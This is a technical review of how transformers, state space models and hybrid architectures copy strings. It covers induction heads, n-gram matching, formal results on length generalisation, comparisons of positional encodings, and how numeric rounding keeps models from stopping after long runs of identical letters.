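*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) tested this more broadly with models of about 150 to 160 million parameters. The task was to find a pair of tokens in a string and write the three tokens after it. Hybrids needed about a tenth as much training data as pure state space models. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, the hybrids with the most attention layers stayed near perfect until the strings were about ten times as long, and beat both Mamba-2 and the transformers. Transformers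 were better at a second task, reporting the position of a token. Writing three tokens is also much easier than copying the whole string.

In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) constructed a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers for selective copying, a task where a number in the input determines which token to copy. The recurrent layer keeps track of the latest number, and the attention layer copies the token that many positions back. In their experiments, trained hybrids matched or beat models with only one kind of layer and up to six times as many parameters.

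Adding attention does not guarantee success on longer inputs. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) studied tasks that require both recall and tracking a changing state. Simple combinations of an LSTM and a transformer failed on longer inputs because attention let them learn shortcuts. Delaying attention training prevented this.

HybrHybrid models get around the fixed-size limit by using memory that grows with the input. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. The researchers let each model read a text, then deleted either the stored attention vectors or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up exact items when they had only the attention vectors,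 but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state, even for very short lists. The recurrent state mattered for other things, such as following an instruction to answer in French. The same division appeared when the researchers combined the attention vectors from one text with the recurrent state from another, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of deleting part of the model's memory.

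A hybrid's memory grows more slowly than a transformer's because only its attention layers store a vector for every token. *Jamba* (2024) found almost no difference on general language benchmarks between one attention layer for every three Mamba layers and one for every seven. At the lower ratio, exact copying depends on only an eighth of these layers. Copying can still fail in hybrids with a higher ratio. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Qwen3.5, which belongs to a hybrid family with one attention layer for every three recurrent layers, kept generating far past the end of a repetitive string.

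## Copying by matching the symbols just written

A transformer can find the next symbol to copy by searching the source for the symbol it just wrote. Suppose it has copied "ba" from "badce". It finds the a in the source and writes the letter after it, which is d. Then it looks up d and writes c, and looks up c and writes e. When it looks up e, it finds the marker at the end of the source, which can serve as its signal to stop. Only the first letter needs separate treatment, because the network has not written anything yet.

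This rule uses neither the string's length nor any position in it, so it works as well for 500 symbols as for five if no symbol occurs twice.

### Induction heads

A transformer layer runs several attention lookups, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A single head can't carry out the rule. After the network writes an a, a head can match it to the a in the source, since both have the same embedding, but the lookup then returns information about the a. The next letter to write is d, and the embedding of d contains no information about the letter before it.

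*What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains how two layers solve this. In the first, a "previous-token head" attends from each token to the one before it and adds the earlier token's identity to the current token's vector, so the vector for d also records that a came before it. In a later layer, an induction head uses this record as its key. The query from the latest a matches the key at d, so the head attends to d and copies it to the output. Neither step depends on what the letters mean. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, Elhage and colleagues discovered the circuit in 2021 in a small two-layer, attention-only transformer.

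Researchers look for induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. For each head, they measure the share of attention that goes from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *What Survives the Reset* counts a head as an induction head if this share averages more than 0.3. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 such heads in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters, when the two copies together had 128 tokens. The same models copied random sequences less accurately as the distance between the copies grew, so having the heads doesn't guarantee an exact copy.

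### How two layers come to work together

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tracked the circuit as it formed. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on 64-token sequences. Each sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, surrounded by other random tokens, and some tokens were much more common than others. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens.

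At first the model learned only which tokens were common. Its error fell on sequences like those in training, but not on test sequences in which all tokens were equally common. Around training step 2,000 it abruptly learned to copy, and its error dropped on both kinds of sequence. A one-layer model trained on the same data never learned to copy.

The weights changed at the same moment. One matrix, W_OV, determines what the first head writes into each vector, and another, W_QK, determines what the second head treats as a match. When the latest token has the vector x and an earlier position carries the shifted vector y, the match depends on

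xᵀ W_QK W_OV y

Early in training, the product of the two matrices looked like noise. At the transition, large values appeared along its diagonal, so it behaved roughly like a multiple of the identity matrix. The expression is then roughly proportional to xᵀy, which tends to be largest when x and y belong to the same token, whichever token that is. Meanwhile, the first head had learned to attend to the previous token, even in completely random sequences. Copying required both layers, one to track position and the other to match tokens.

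The test shows that the rule carried over to longer segments and new frequencies. It used only tokens the model had seen in training, so it doesn't show whether the rule would work for new symbols.

The model learned the rule only when the training data was varied enough. Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with segments from a fixed pool instead of new ones each time. Shrinking the pool from 1,000 segments to 750 slowed learning. With fewer than 740, the model failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps, though with a small pool it could memorise the segments and score well on them. The memorising models' attention patterns also looked very different from those of models that learned the rule.

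Song and colleagues then tested whether large pretrained models depend on the same circuit. They found a small subspace, 50 dimensions in GPT-2, through which previous-token heads pass information to induction heads. Removing this subspace from the attention calculation in a quarter of all heads greatly reduced the models' accuracy at continuing a repeated random segment. Keeping only the subspace in those heads reduced accuracy only slightly. These interventions are better evidence than attention scores, because a head can attend to the right token without the model using the result.

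### When the same letters occur twice

Looking up a single letter fails when that letter occurs more than once with different successors. In "badcebbadecaed", the 14-letter string from the first table, e occurs three times, followed first by b, then by c, then by d. A longer search key helps. The network can look up the last n tokens it wrote, called an n-gram, and write the token that followed the same n-gram in the source.

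With n = 3, the string still causes an error, because "bad" occurs twice. A c follows it the first time and an e the second time. What goes wrong depends on which occurrence the network picks:

- If it always picks the first, it copies "badcebbad" correctly and then writes c instead of e. Every later lookup leads back through the same letters, so it writes "cebbad" over and over and never stops.
- If it always picks the second, it writes e after its first "bad" and continues from there. The result is "badecaed", which leaves out six letters.

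Guo and colleagues found that chatbots copying repetitive text sometimes ran too long and sometimes stopped early. The example works with n = 4 because no run of four letters occurs twice.

### A construction with two layers

Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can match n-grams of any chosen length. Their construction uses a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads attend only to the last m tokens, including the current one, with a different m for each head. The remaining heads attend to the whole context and get no positional information.

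The heads with short windows sit in the first layer. Each one gives equal weight to all the tokens it can see, so it computes a plain average of their vectors. If hₜ is the average over the last t tokens, then

(t + 1)hₜ₊₁ − t·hₜ

is the vector of the token exactly t places back. For example, suppose that the last three tokens are b, a and d. Three times their average is b + a + d, twice the average of the last two is a + d, and the difference is b. By repeating this for each t, the network recovers its last few tokens one by one and in order. It then gives every token a key made from the n tokens before it, and a query made from the last n tokens including itself.

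In the second layer, a head with no window limit compares the latest query with all the keys. If no n-gram repeats, the token to copy has the highest score, and the network can multiply all the scores by a large factor so that softmax puts nearly all the weight on that token. The first n letters of the copy have no complete n-gram before them, so the construction marks the first n places after the start marker and after the copy marker, and matches those marks instead.

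The error of this transformer is smaller than the probability that the source contains a repeated n-gram. For a random string of L symbols, each drawn with equal probability from an alphabet of D, Jelassi and colleagues prove that this probability is less than

L²D^(−n)

The bound holds because a string has fewer than L² pairs of places where two n-grams could start, and any given pair matches with probability D^(−n). Counting each pair only once gives less than half the bound. Increasing n by one divides the bound by D, so the network's width only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

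### Why a small alphabet makes long copying hard

With 26 letters and n = 5, the bound is about 0.0002 for strings of 50 letters and 0.08 for strings of 1,000. With two symbols there are only 32 different 5-grams. A string of 37 symbols contains 33 overlapping 5-grams, so at least one must occur twice.

| Alphabet | Different 5-grams | Bound at 50 symbols | Bound at 1,000 symbols | Length that forces a repeated 5-gram | n needed for a bound below 0.1 at 1,000 symbols |
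|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 letters | 11,881,376 | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 11,881,381 | 5 |
| 5 letters | 3,125 | 0.8 | above 1 (no information) | 3,130 | 11 |
| 2 symbols | 32 | above 1 (no information) | above 1 (no information) | 37 | 24 |

A network that copies by matching therefore needs a much longer search key when the alphabet is small. A string of 30 letters with only three distinct letters must repeat a 3-gram, because it contains 28 3-grams and only 27 different ones are possible. The network can copy a string of 30 different letters by looking up one letter at a time. In the grid of lengths and vocabularies described earlier, the cells with few distinct letters are thus the hard ones for a matching network that has usable embeddings for every letter.

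A fixed n also explains how a network could copy almost perfectly in training and then fail on longer strings. Suppose a network trained on random strings of up to 10 letters from a to e learns to match 4-grams. A 10-letter string contains on average 0.03 pairs of identical 4-grams, so the network would copy about 97% of the training strings or more. A 30-letter string contains 0.56 such pairs on average and a 100-letter string contains 7.4, so the same rule would fail more often as strings get longer.

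### Evidence that trained transformers match n-grams

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters. Those with ALiBi or no positional encoding did far better on longer strings than those with RoPE. A transformer with Hard-ALiBi copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, although its training context held only 420 tokens, filled with several short examples at a time.

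To test whether this model matched n-grams, they took random strings and overwrote one n-gram in each with a copy of another from the same string, so that the same letters usually had two different successors. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell when they were five letters or longer. They also calculated how often a perfect 5-gram matcher would succeed at each length, and the trained model's accuracy was close to those rates.

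The two results support each other, because planted duplicates should not cause errors in a model that finds its place by counting positions. But they only describe behaviour and do not show that the weights resemble the construction. The best version of the model had six heads with short windows in each layer. The construction needs windows of one to six tokens for n = 5, but the trained model had 12 layers and could have combined information in other ways.

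The near-perfect score at 1,000 letters also depends on the test strings. Random strings over 26 letters seldom contain a repeated 5-gram, even at that length, so they rarely expose the method's weakness. Guo and colleagues found that the same encoding fails on long runs of one letter.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) compared copying strings with no repeated symbols to copying strings with only two possible symbols. On the task without repeats, models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. On the two-symbol task, models failed to generalise to longer strings. Untrained positions can't explain the difference, because the models used a learned vector for each position and the training examples were shifted around the context so that every vector was trained.

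### Programs that transformers learn easily

Zhou and colleagues propose a general explanation based on RASP, a programming language designed to describe what a transformer can compute. A RASP program can transform each token separately or combine tokens through an attention-like operation, but it can't contain loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues restrict the language further to operations they expect a transformer to learn in a way that works at all lengths, and call the result RASP-L.

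The most important restriction for copying is that a RASP-L program can't add, subtract or divide positions. It can check which of two positions comes first, and can move to the next or previous position. Zhou and colleagues argue that the position vectors a network learns for such arithmetic on strings of 20 tokens are unlikely to work on strings of 50.

Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

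- A single transformer can represent the correct rule for inputs of every length.
- A simple RASP-L program can express that rule.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

Copying a string whose symbols are all different meets the second condition, since an induction head is a short RASP-L program. If the string uses only two symbols, matching a single token no longer works, and the obvious alternative, going back exactly L tokens, requires arithmetic on positions. The n-gram matcher takes more steps than a single-token lookup, but for a small fixed n it still uses only permitted operations, which fits the success of Jelassi and colleagues' models on random letters.

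The third condition is easy to violate. In a related counting task, models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all. The small pool of segments in Song and colleagues' experiment also violated it, because a model could fit the training data as well by memorising the segments as by learning the copying rule.

The conjecture agreed with the results on all seven tasks in the main comparison. Models generalised on the four tasks that had simple programs, but not on the three that didn't (copying with two symbols, addition and parity). The conjecture also led to a successful prediction about addition. Adding two numbers requires finding their matching digits, which normally involves arithmetic on positions. Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit so that the model could find matching digits by their labels, and had it write the answer in reverse. Most models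 trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers.

Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that it predicts which tasks will generalise without claiming that the trained weights implement the program. It applies only to models that have nearly mastered their training distribution, and it allows for accuracy to decline at greater lengths. Its predictions of failure are less certain because Zhou and colleagues classed a task as hard when they could not write a simple program for it, which does not prove that no such program exists.

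### What C-RASP proves about copying

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) closed part of this gap in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by using C-RASP, a more precisely defined language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that have some property, add and compare such counts, and combine the answers with "and" and "not". The version that Huang and colleagues use for copying can also refer to nearby positions, such as the one immediately before, and to positions that recur with a fixed period.

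Such a program can predict the next letter by matching. For each pair of letters, it counts how often the second has directly followed the first. If the latest letter is a and the only pair so far that starts with a is "ad", it predicts d. An alphabet of five letters requires 25 counts, whatever the length of the string.

The main theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length n, the procedure considers transformers that can process n tokens and that give the correct output on every string of up to n/2 tokens. Among these it selects one that is nearly as simple as possible. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision and size of the weights, and how strongly distant positions attend to each other because of position alone. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then beyond some length N₀ every transformer that the procedure selects will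 be correct on all strings of up to n tokens. Real training is different in several ways:

- The procedure fits every possible string up to n/2, while real training uses a sample.
- It always finds a nearly simplest solution, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent would.
- The theorem doesn't give a value for N₀.
- It covers learned position vectors and NoPE, but not RoPE or ALiBi.

The guarantee includes copying strings in which every symbol is different. But the alphabet is fixed, and such a string can't be longer than its alphabet, so the alphabet must grow for these strings to grow without limit. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose idealised training can increase the alphabet along with the string length.

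Huang and colleagues also prove that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. They split the input between Alice, who has the first half, containing the source, and Bob, who has the second half, where the copy belongs. If a C-RASP program existed for the task, Alice could send Bob a message of only C log N bits, where N is the length of her half and C is a constant, and Bob could then work out everything the transformer computes in his half. The message can be this short because the program can use position only to pick out nearby tokens or a repeating pattern. The distant tokens fall into a fixed number of groups, so Alice has to send only a count and a total for each.

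With a correct copying transformer, Bob could check whether his string was identical to Alice's, which is known to require a message about as long as the string. If C were 100, Alice's message for a string of 10,000 binary symbols would have only about 1,330 bits, which is far too few. This resembles the counting argument for recurrent networks, although the transformer stores every token. Its restricted use of position lets only a small amount of information about the whole source reach the copy.

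The result is compatible with the construction of Jelassi and colleagues, which copies most random strings and needs a wider network as the strings get longer. Huang and colleagues rule out a single rule of limited complexity that copies every string at every length. They prove that, for some choice of steadily increasing training lengths, the idealised procedure keeps producing transformers that fail when the test strings are long enough. This does not mean that a model must fail at twice its training length.

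Their experiments matched the theory. They trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Copying generalised well when symbols did not repeat and poorly when they did. They also tested transformers on 17 formal languages. The models generalised on the 13 for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. Model settings were chosen partly by performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so only the results for 101 to 150 tokens test lengths that were not used in choosing them. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the same framework to retrieval and copying tasks. When tokens can repeat, only some of these tasks have a C-RASP program.

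### How long the training strings must be

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) later gave the first bounds on the unspecified length N₀ for transformers with one or two layers, in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They look for a length N such that any two transformers of a given kind that agree on all strings of up to N tokens must nearly agree on all longer ones. If one of the two computes the correct rule, the other has learned it. To prove a bound, they show that for every long string there is a short one on which each transformer behaves almost as it does on the long one.

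One of their examples is close to copying. The model has to find all earlier occurrences of the last k tokens and predict how often each token followed them. They argue, partly informally, that training strings of length about ε^(−ck²) are enough for an error of ε, where c is a constant. Going from k = 1 to k = 5 multiplies the exponent by 25. This is an upper bound, and much shorter strings may be enough in practice. In their experiments with two-layer transformers, the error on long inputs increased with both k and the size of the alphabet. So although a larger alphabet helps by making repeated n-grams rarer, it also means the model needs longer training strings to learn the matching rule.

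*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for all C-RASP programs of depth two, or for the corresponding transformers. This holds even if the learner sees every string up to the training length, fits them all perfectly and knows the maximum size of the correct program. The proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs that accept a string only if the equation has a solution. An algorithm for the training length could be used to decide whether any such equation has a solution, by testing all strings up to that length, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this.

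Yang and colleagues do obtain a bound for transformers that use fixed precision throughout, including inside attention. Strings of a length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and some programs require that length. These results concern the hardest programs of a given size, so they don't imply that an induction head is hard to learn. The models of Zhou and colleagues learned to copy different symbols from strings of at most 40 symbols.

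The number of training strings matters as well as their length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) combine the two in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. In one version of their learning model, the learner tries random weights until it finds a set that fits all the training strings. They first calculate a length C such that two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C tokens agree on every string. If the learner then trains on N random strings of up to K tokens over an alphabet of s symbols, its error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by

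N · P(X ≥ C)

where X is the number of successes in K independent trials, each with probability 1/s. The constant depends on the sizes of the two networks and on the alphabet.

Suppose that s = 5 and C = 10, which is much smaller than a realistic value. At K = 10, the probability is about one in 10 million, so the learner would need an enormous number of strings. At K = 50, it is 0.56, which reduces the required number by a factor of more than five million. At K = 100, it is 0.998, so doubling the length from 50 reduces the number by less than half. Below K = 10, there is no guarantee, however many strings the learner sees. In the experiments too, a few long strings could be much more useful than many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

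Henry and colleagues assume that a transformer of fixed size can represent the correct rule exactly. No such transformer exists for copying arbitrary strings over a fixed alphabet, so the guarantee does not apply to this task, even with longer strings or more of them.

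## Copying by position, and knowing when to stop

After writing k letters, a network that copies by position takes letter k + 1 of the source, whatever that letter is. Repeated letters can't make it lose its place, because it doesn't use the letters to keep track. After copying all L letters, it reaches the end-of-input marker at the next source position and stops. The method requires the network to find position k + 1 at each step, which is the hard part.

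### Why the distance depends on the length

In Guo and colleagues' version of the task, two markers follow the string, so the next letter is one step farther back than the L steps given earlier for a single marker. If the start marker is at position 0, letter k + 1 is at position k + 1 and the copy marker is at position L + 2. After k letters of the copy, the latest token is at position L + 2 + k, so the network has to look back

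(L + 2 + k) − (k + 1) = L + 1

steps. The k cancels out, which means that the distance stays the same throughout a copy. But it is different for every string length.

Attention can easily handle a single fixed distance. With RoPE, for example, a head can learn to look exactly 6 tokens back. This head copies any five-letter string correctly and stops in the right place, but given the six-letter string "badceb", it starts at the second letter, writes "adceb" and stops. Guo and colleagues point out that if the length and the step were both fixed, a circuit could copy with a single wire from the right input position to the output. But a transformer has to use the same weights for every length and step.

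A network trained to copy strings of up to 10 letters never has to look back more than 11 steps to find the next letter, but copying a 12-letter string requires looking back 13. The training examples do contain tokens 13 steps apart, but the earlier token is never the right one to copy, so the network is never trained to copy from that far back.

A two-layer network can avoid the changing distance by numbering the tokens. The first layer numbers each source letter by its distance from the start marker, and each copied letter by its distance from the copy marker. After writing "bad", the network is 3 steps past the copy marker, so the second layer looks for source letter number 4, which is c in "badce". Neither number depends on L. However, a 12-letter string uses the numbers 12 and 13, while the training strings only went up to 11, so the method works on longer strings only if the network's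 way of representing numbers continues past the training range.

### What one or two layers can do

Wen and colleagues state a theorem that no one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant encoding can copy every string of up to five zeros and ones. A shift-invariant encoding uses only the distance between two tokens. RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE all have this property.

A single layer can fail to copy strings of different lengths because the distance back to the correct symbol changes with the length. Suppose two markers follow the string. To copy five symbols, the layer must give more weight to the symbol 6 steps back than to the one 4 steps back. At the last step of copying three symbols, the correct symbol is 4 steps back and the first symbol of the string is 6 steps back, so the layer must do the opposite. If the latest symbol is the same in both cases, the layer weights the two distances the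 same way each time and cannot meet both requirements.

The printed proof does not account for the effect of one symbol in the partial copy. The argument still works if every 0 that the layer reads counts towards writing 0 and every 1 counts towards writing 1, but the theorem also covers cases where this is not true.

Wen and colleagues also prove that a two-layer model with RoPE in its first layer can copy binary strings up to a chosen maximum length. Their construction uses the numbering method. Each source symbol divides its attention between the last two tokens before the string, in a ratio that depends on the symbol's distance from them. Each copied symbol does the same with the last two tokens before the copy. The second layer then attends to the source symbol with the matching ratio.

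The ratios are very close together. If the maximum length is 1,000, the ratio is about 1.466 for the 500th symbol and 1.467 for the 501st, so the second layer needs large weights to tell them apart. The length the theorem guarantees grows almost with the square of the limit on the size of the weights. Wen and colleagues note that no such network could work for every length L, because with bounded weights, the largest share of attention any one token can receive shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

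So a two-layer transformer can copy by position, and if trained transformers don't, part of the reason must be that training finds a different solution. The proof doesn't show that training could find this one. It also relies on RoPE rotation speeds chosen to suit the maximum length, and it covers only the copied symbols, not when to stop.

### Trained models mix the two methods

When two symbols are equally likely, a network can copy 100-symbol strings by matching. Two unrelated runs of 17 symbols have about a 1 in 131,000 chance of being identical, so a 17-symbol search key will usually find the right place. If one symbol makes up 95% of the string, that chance rises to about 18%, and matching becomes almost useless.

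Wen and colleagues found that transformers trained on equally likely symbols did poorly when one symbol was more common, which suggests that they had learned to match short runs. Models trained on unbalanced strings of 1 to 100 symbols did almost perfectly on every kind of test string, as long as the strings were no longer than those in training. These models must have learned something beyond matching short runs, but it did not carry over to longer strings.

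To find out what the models were doing, Wen and colleagues looked at the attention of a small RoPE model trained on unbalanced strings. The model had two heads in its first layer and one in its second. They examined its attention on a 100-symbol string, within the training range, that it had copied incorrectly.

Attention in the first layer followed two patterns. Many tokens attended to the markers around the source string, as they would if the model were computing their positions. Tokens also attended to others a fixed distance behind them, which is how a matching network collects the symbols just written. The head in the second layer should have attended only to the next source symbol, but it also gave high weight to wrong symbols nearby, at regular intervals.

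On a string longer than any in training, attention to the markers became patchy and then broke down once the copy passed the training length. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model combines a positional method that works only at familiar lengths with a matching method that fails on repetitive strings. This would explain why both length and repetition cause errors. But their evidence comes from a few attention maps. Wen and colleagues did not test whether removing either pattern changed the output, a test Song and colleagues did run on induction heads.

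### How the standard encodings compare

Earlier studies suggested that a better positional encoding might solve much of the problem. Later tests on more repetitive strings gave much worse results.

| Study | Training strings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | ten tasks, mostly up to length 20 | NoPE did best on longer inputs, ALiBi was in the middle and RoPE did poorly |
| Jelassi and colleagues | random letters, up to 50 | ALiBi and NoPE did far better than RoPE on longer strings |
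| Wen and colleagues | two symbols, often unbalanced, up to 100 | none of the standard encodings worked reliably on longer strings |
| Guo and colleagues | mostly long runs of letters, up to 2,000 | all did poorly on identical letters, even within the training range |

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained transformers with about 107 million parameters and tested them on inputs up to twice the training length. The sinusoidal encoding, used in the original transformer, adds a fixed pattern of waves to each token's vector to mark its absolute position. It did about as badly as RoPE. The T5 encoding adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens, with one shared number for all large distances. It did best among the explicit encodings, but NoPE did as well or better.

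Although NoPE adds no information about position, Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a NoPE model's first layer can still compute each token's position, and that later layers can use this to compare distances. For example, if a head attends equally to every token so far, the start marker gets 1/t of the attention at the t-th token. Trained NoPE models had attention patterns most like those of T5.

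Their overall ranking averages ten tasks, including sorting and addition, so it doesn't mainly measure copying. NoPE did well on their main copying test, but Huang and colleagues point out that only one of the study's three versions of the copying task matches copying arbitrary strings. On that version, neither NoPE nor the sinusoidal encoding worked at twice the training length. NoPE also did poorly in Huang and colleagues' own test of induction heads, even after an extensive search for good training settings.

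Jelassi and colleagues suggest that RoPE did worse in their experiments because its rotations change more abruptly on longer inputs than ALiBi's steady penalties do. But a model could copy most of their random strings by matching, so their comparison measures how well each encoding supports matching at longer lengths and provides little evidence about copying by position.

Wen and colleagues made matching much harder by using only two symbols. They tested RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE and a RoPE-NoPE hybrid in 12-layer transformers, averaging results over eight training runs per encoding. The transformers failed to copy reliably beyond 100 symbols with any of the encodings.

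Larger models also failed to copy strings much longer than those they were trained on. Wen and colleagues trained RoPE language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then on 200,000 copying examples with unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The largest model correctly copied 99.6% of such strings in the 1,000-symbol test, 26.8% in the 2,000-symbol test and none in the 4,000-symbol test. The smaller models did worse at 2,000. Training the 730-million-parameter model on almost seven times as much ordinary text raised its score at 2,000 from 11% to 29%, but it still copied no strings correctly at 4,000.

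All these models also copied fewer than a quarter of the strings made by repeated doubling, even in the 1,000-symbol test. Within their training range, the small models trained only on copying had handled such strings well. The difference may be because training on ordinary text, where matching usually works, makes a model rely more on matching.

### Stopping after a run of identical letters

Suppose the source is 2,000 copies of the letter b. Each letter of the copy is easy to predict because it is always b. The only hard part is deciding when to stop. The letters in the source and the copy give no local sign of where that is, so the model has to keep track of how many it has written. If it could tell the length only to within 1%, it would have about 40 possible stopping points.

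Matching doesn't help here. A model that looks up the last five letters finds "bbbbb" at 1,996 places in the source. The next token is another b at 1,995 of them and the end-of-input marker only at the last. If the model gives all the matches equal weight, the marker gets about 0.05% of the attention and the model keeps writing b. If it favours the last match in the source, it stops as soon as it has written five letters. Chatbots made both kinds of error in Guo and colleagues' tests.

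Copying by position would solve the problem, but positions are harder to work out when the letters are identical. Guo and colleagues explain that all the b's have the same value vector in the first layer, so moving attention from one b to another doesn't change the layer's output. RoPE and ALiBi change only how attention is distributed, so they can affect this output only by changing how much attention goes to other tokens, such as the markers.

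The marker's share of attention does contain information about the count, but one more letter changes it very little. If the marker counts for w times as much as a letter and there are S letters in total, its share is

w / (w + S)

Near the end of this copy, S is about 4,000. Even with the best choice of w, adding one letter changes the share by only about 0.00006. The network has to detect that change at exactly the right step.

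### How rounding makes a model lose count

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small number to a large one can have no effect. The bfloat16 format, which is widely used for neural networks, keeps eight significant binary digits. In this format, 256 + 1 = 256, because the next number it can store is 258 and the exact result, 257, is rounded down. A program that counts by adding ones in bfloat16 will never get past 256.

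Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of rounding can prevent a transformer from stopping correctly. Their argument follows the model as it writes a long run of b's after a fixed prompt:

1. Every b starts with the same embedding, so all the b's in the run enter the first layer as identical vectors.
2. When an attention head in this layer processes the latest b, it goes through the context from left to right and adds up the weights and weighted values of the tokens. It reads the prompt first, then a long block of identical b's, then the few nearest b's, for which the positional encoding may matter.
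3. Each b in the long block adds the same amount, so rounding eventually stops the totals from changing. From then on, making the block longer has no effect on the result.
4. All later b's therefore leave the first layer with identical vectors. The same argument applies to the second layer, starting from that point in the run, and then to each layer above it.

Beyond some number of b's, another b no longer changes the model's prediction. If the model uses p-bit numbers, this happens after at most

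κ = Σ (nₗ + 2^p)

letters. The sum runs over the layers, and nₗ is the distance beyond which the positional encoding in layer l treats all tokens the same.

Now suppose the source has L b's, where L is greater than κ. The model must predict b after copying L − 1 letters and the end marker after copying L. But it makes the same prediction in both cases, so if it writes the last b, it will write another and continue until it runs out of context. Even an exact measure of the source's length doesn't prevent this, because the model can't determine how many letters it has copied. Making the network wider doesn't help either.

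For a six-layer NoPE model with 8-bit numbers, κ is 6 × 256 = 1,536. With 16-bit numbers, it is 393,216. These are upper limits, and rounding can make the count fail much sooner. In the bfloat16 example, the total stopped changing at 256, although the format has 16 bits.

The theorem covers only some models and one way of doing the arithmetic:

- It applies to NoPE, to Hard-ALiBi with windows of at most 2^p tokens, and to a version of ALiBi that calculates its penalties by repeated addition with rounding. It doesn't apply to RoPE, to the sinusoidal encoding or to ALiBi penalties calculated directly by multiplication.
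- It assumes that the computer adds the terms of each softmax one at a time, from left to right, and rounds after every step. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other ways of adding. With exact sums, the marker's share would keep changing.
- The general result concerns a series of models built for longer and longer maximum lengths N. The number of layers times 2^p must grow more slowly than N. When N is large enough, every model in the series then fails on identical strings with lengths between N/3 and N/2.

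The assumption about addition matters in practice. If a program adds ones to a running total in 32-bit floating point, the total stops growing only after about 16.8 million steps. The theorem therefore can't by itself explain why a real model fails at 2,000 letters, unless the model adds its totals at very low precision.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had found a related problem in *Transformers need glasses!* According to Guo and colleagues, the paper assumes that the influence of position fades with distance. It then shows that, in a fixed model, the final vectors for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Guo and colleagues prove that with rounded addition the two vectors become exactly equal after a known number of letters, and that this can still happen when the model's depth and precision increase with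 the maximum length.

The earlier result may matter more for models that add accurately. In the example with 2,000 b's, each new letter changes the marker's share by at most 0.00006. Near 0.5, bfloat16 numbers are 0.002 to 0.004 apart, so a model that stores the share in this format may have to write 30 or more letters before the stored number changes. Several heads with different weights could narrow the count further, but training would have to coordinate them.

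### Results near the training limit

Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with five encodings on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters. One tenth of the training strings were random, one tenth repeated a single letter, and the rest were made of runs of varying length. The table shows the share of strings copied exactly at length 1,993, including the end marker. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

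| Encoding | Random letters | Runs averaging 101 letters | Identical letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.75 ± 0.24 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.08 |
| RoPE | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.37 |
| ALiBi | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.08 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.22 ± 0.13 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.04 |

These strings were all within the training range, and the models had trained on all three kinds. Four of the five encodings gave nearly perfect copies of random strings, yet none averaged more than 26% on strings of identical letters. Since the letters in that test are easy to predict, most of the errors probably came from stopping at the wrong point.

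The difference between matching and counting is clearest with Hard-ALiBi, an encoding designed for matching short sequences of letters. As might be expected, it copied every random string correctly. When the strings had runs of a repeated letter averaging 101 letters, its accuracy fell to 22%, because a short search key inside a long run matches almost everywhere in that run.

RoPE and ALiBi did much better on these strings, and RoPE was far ahead of NoPE, the opposite of the earlier results on longer strings. The two kinds of test require different abilities. NoPE may work well for matching letters at unfamiliar distances, but it does little to help a model count through a long run.

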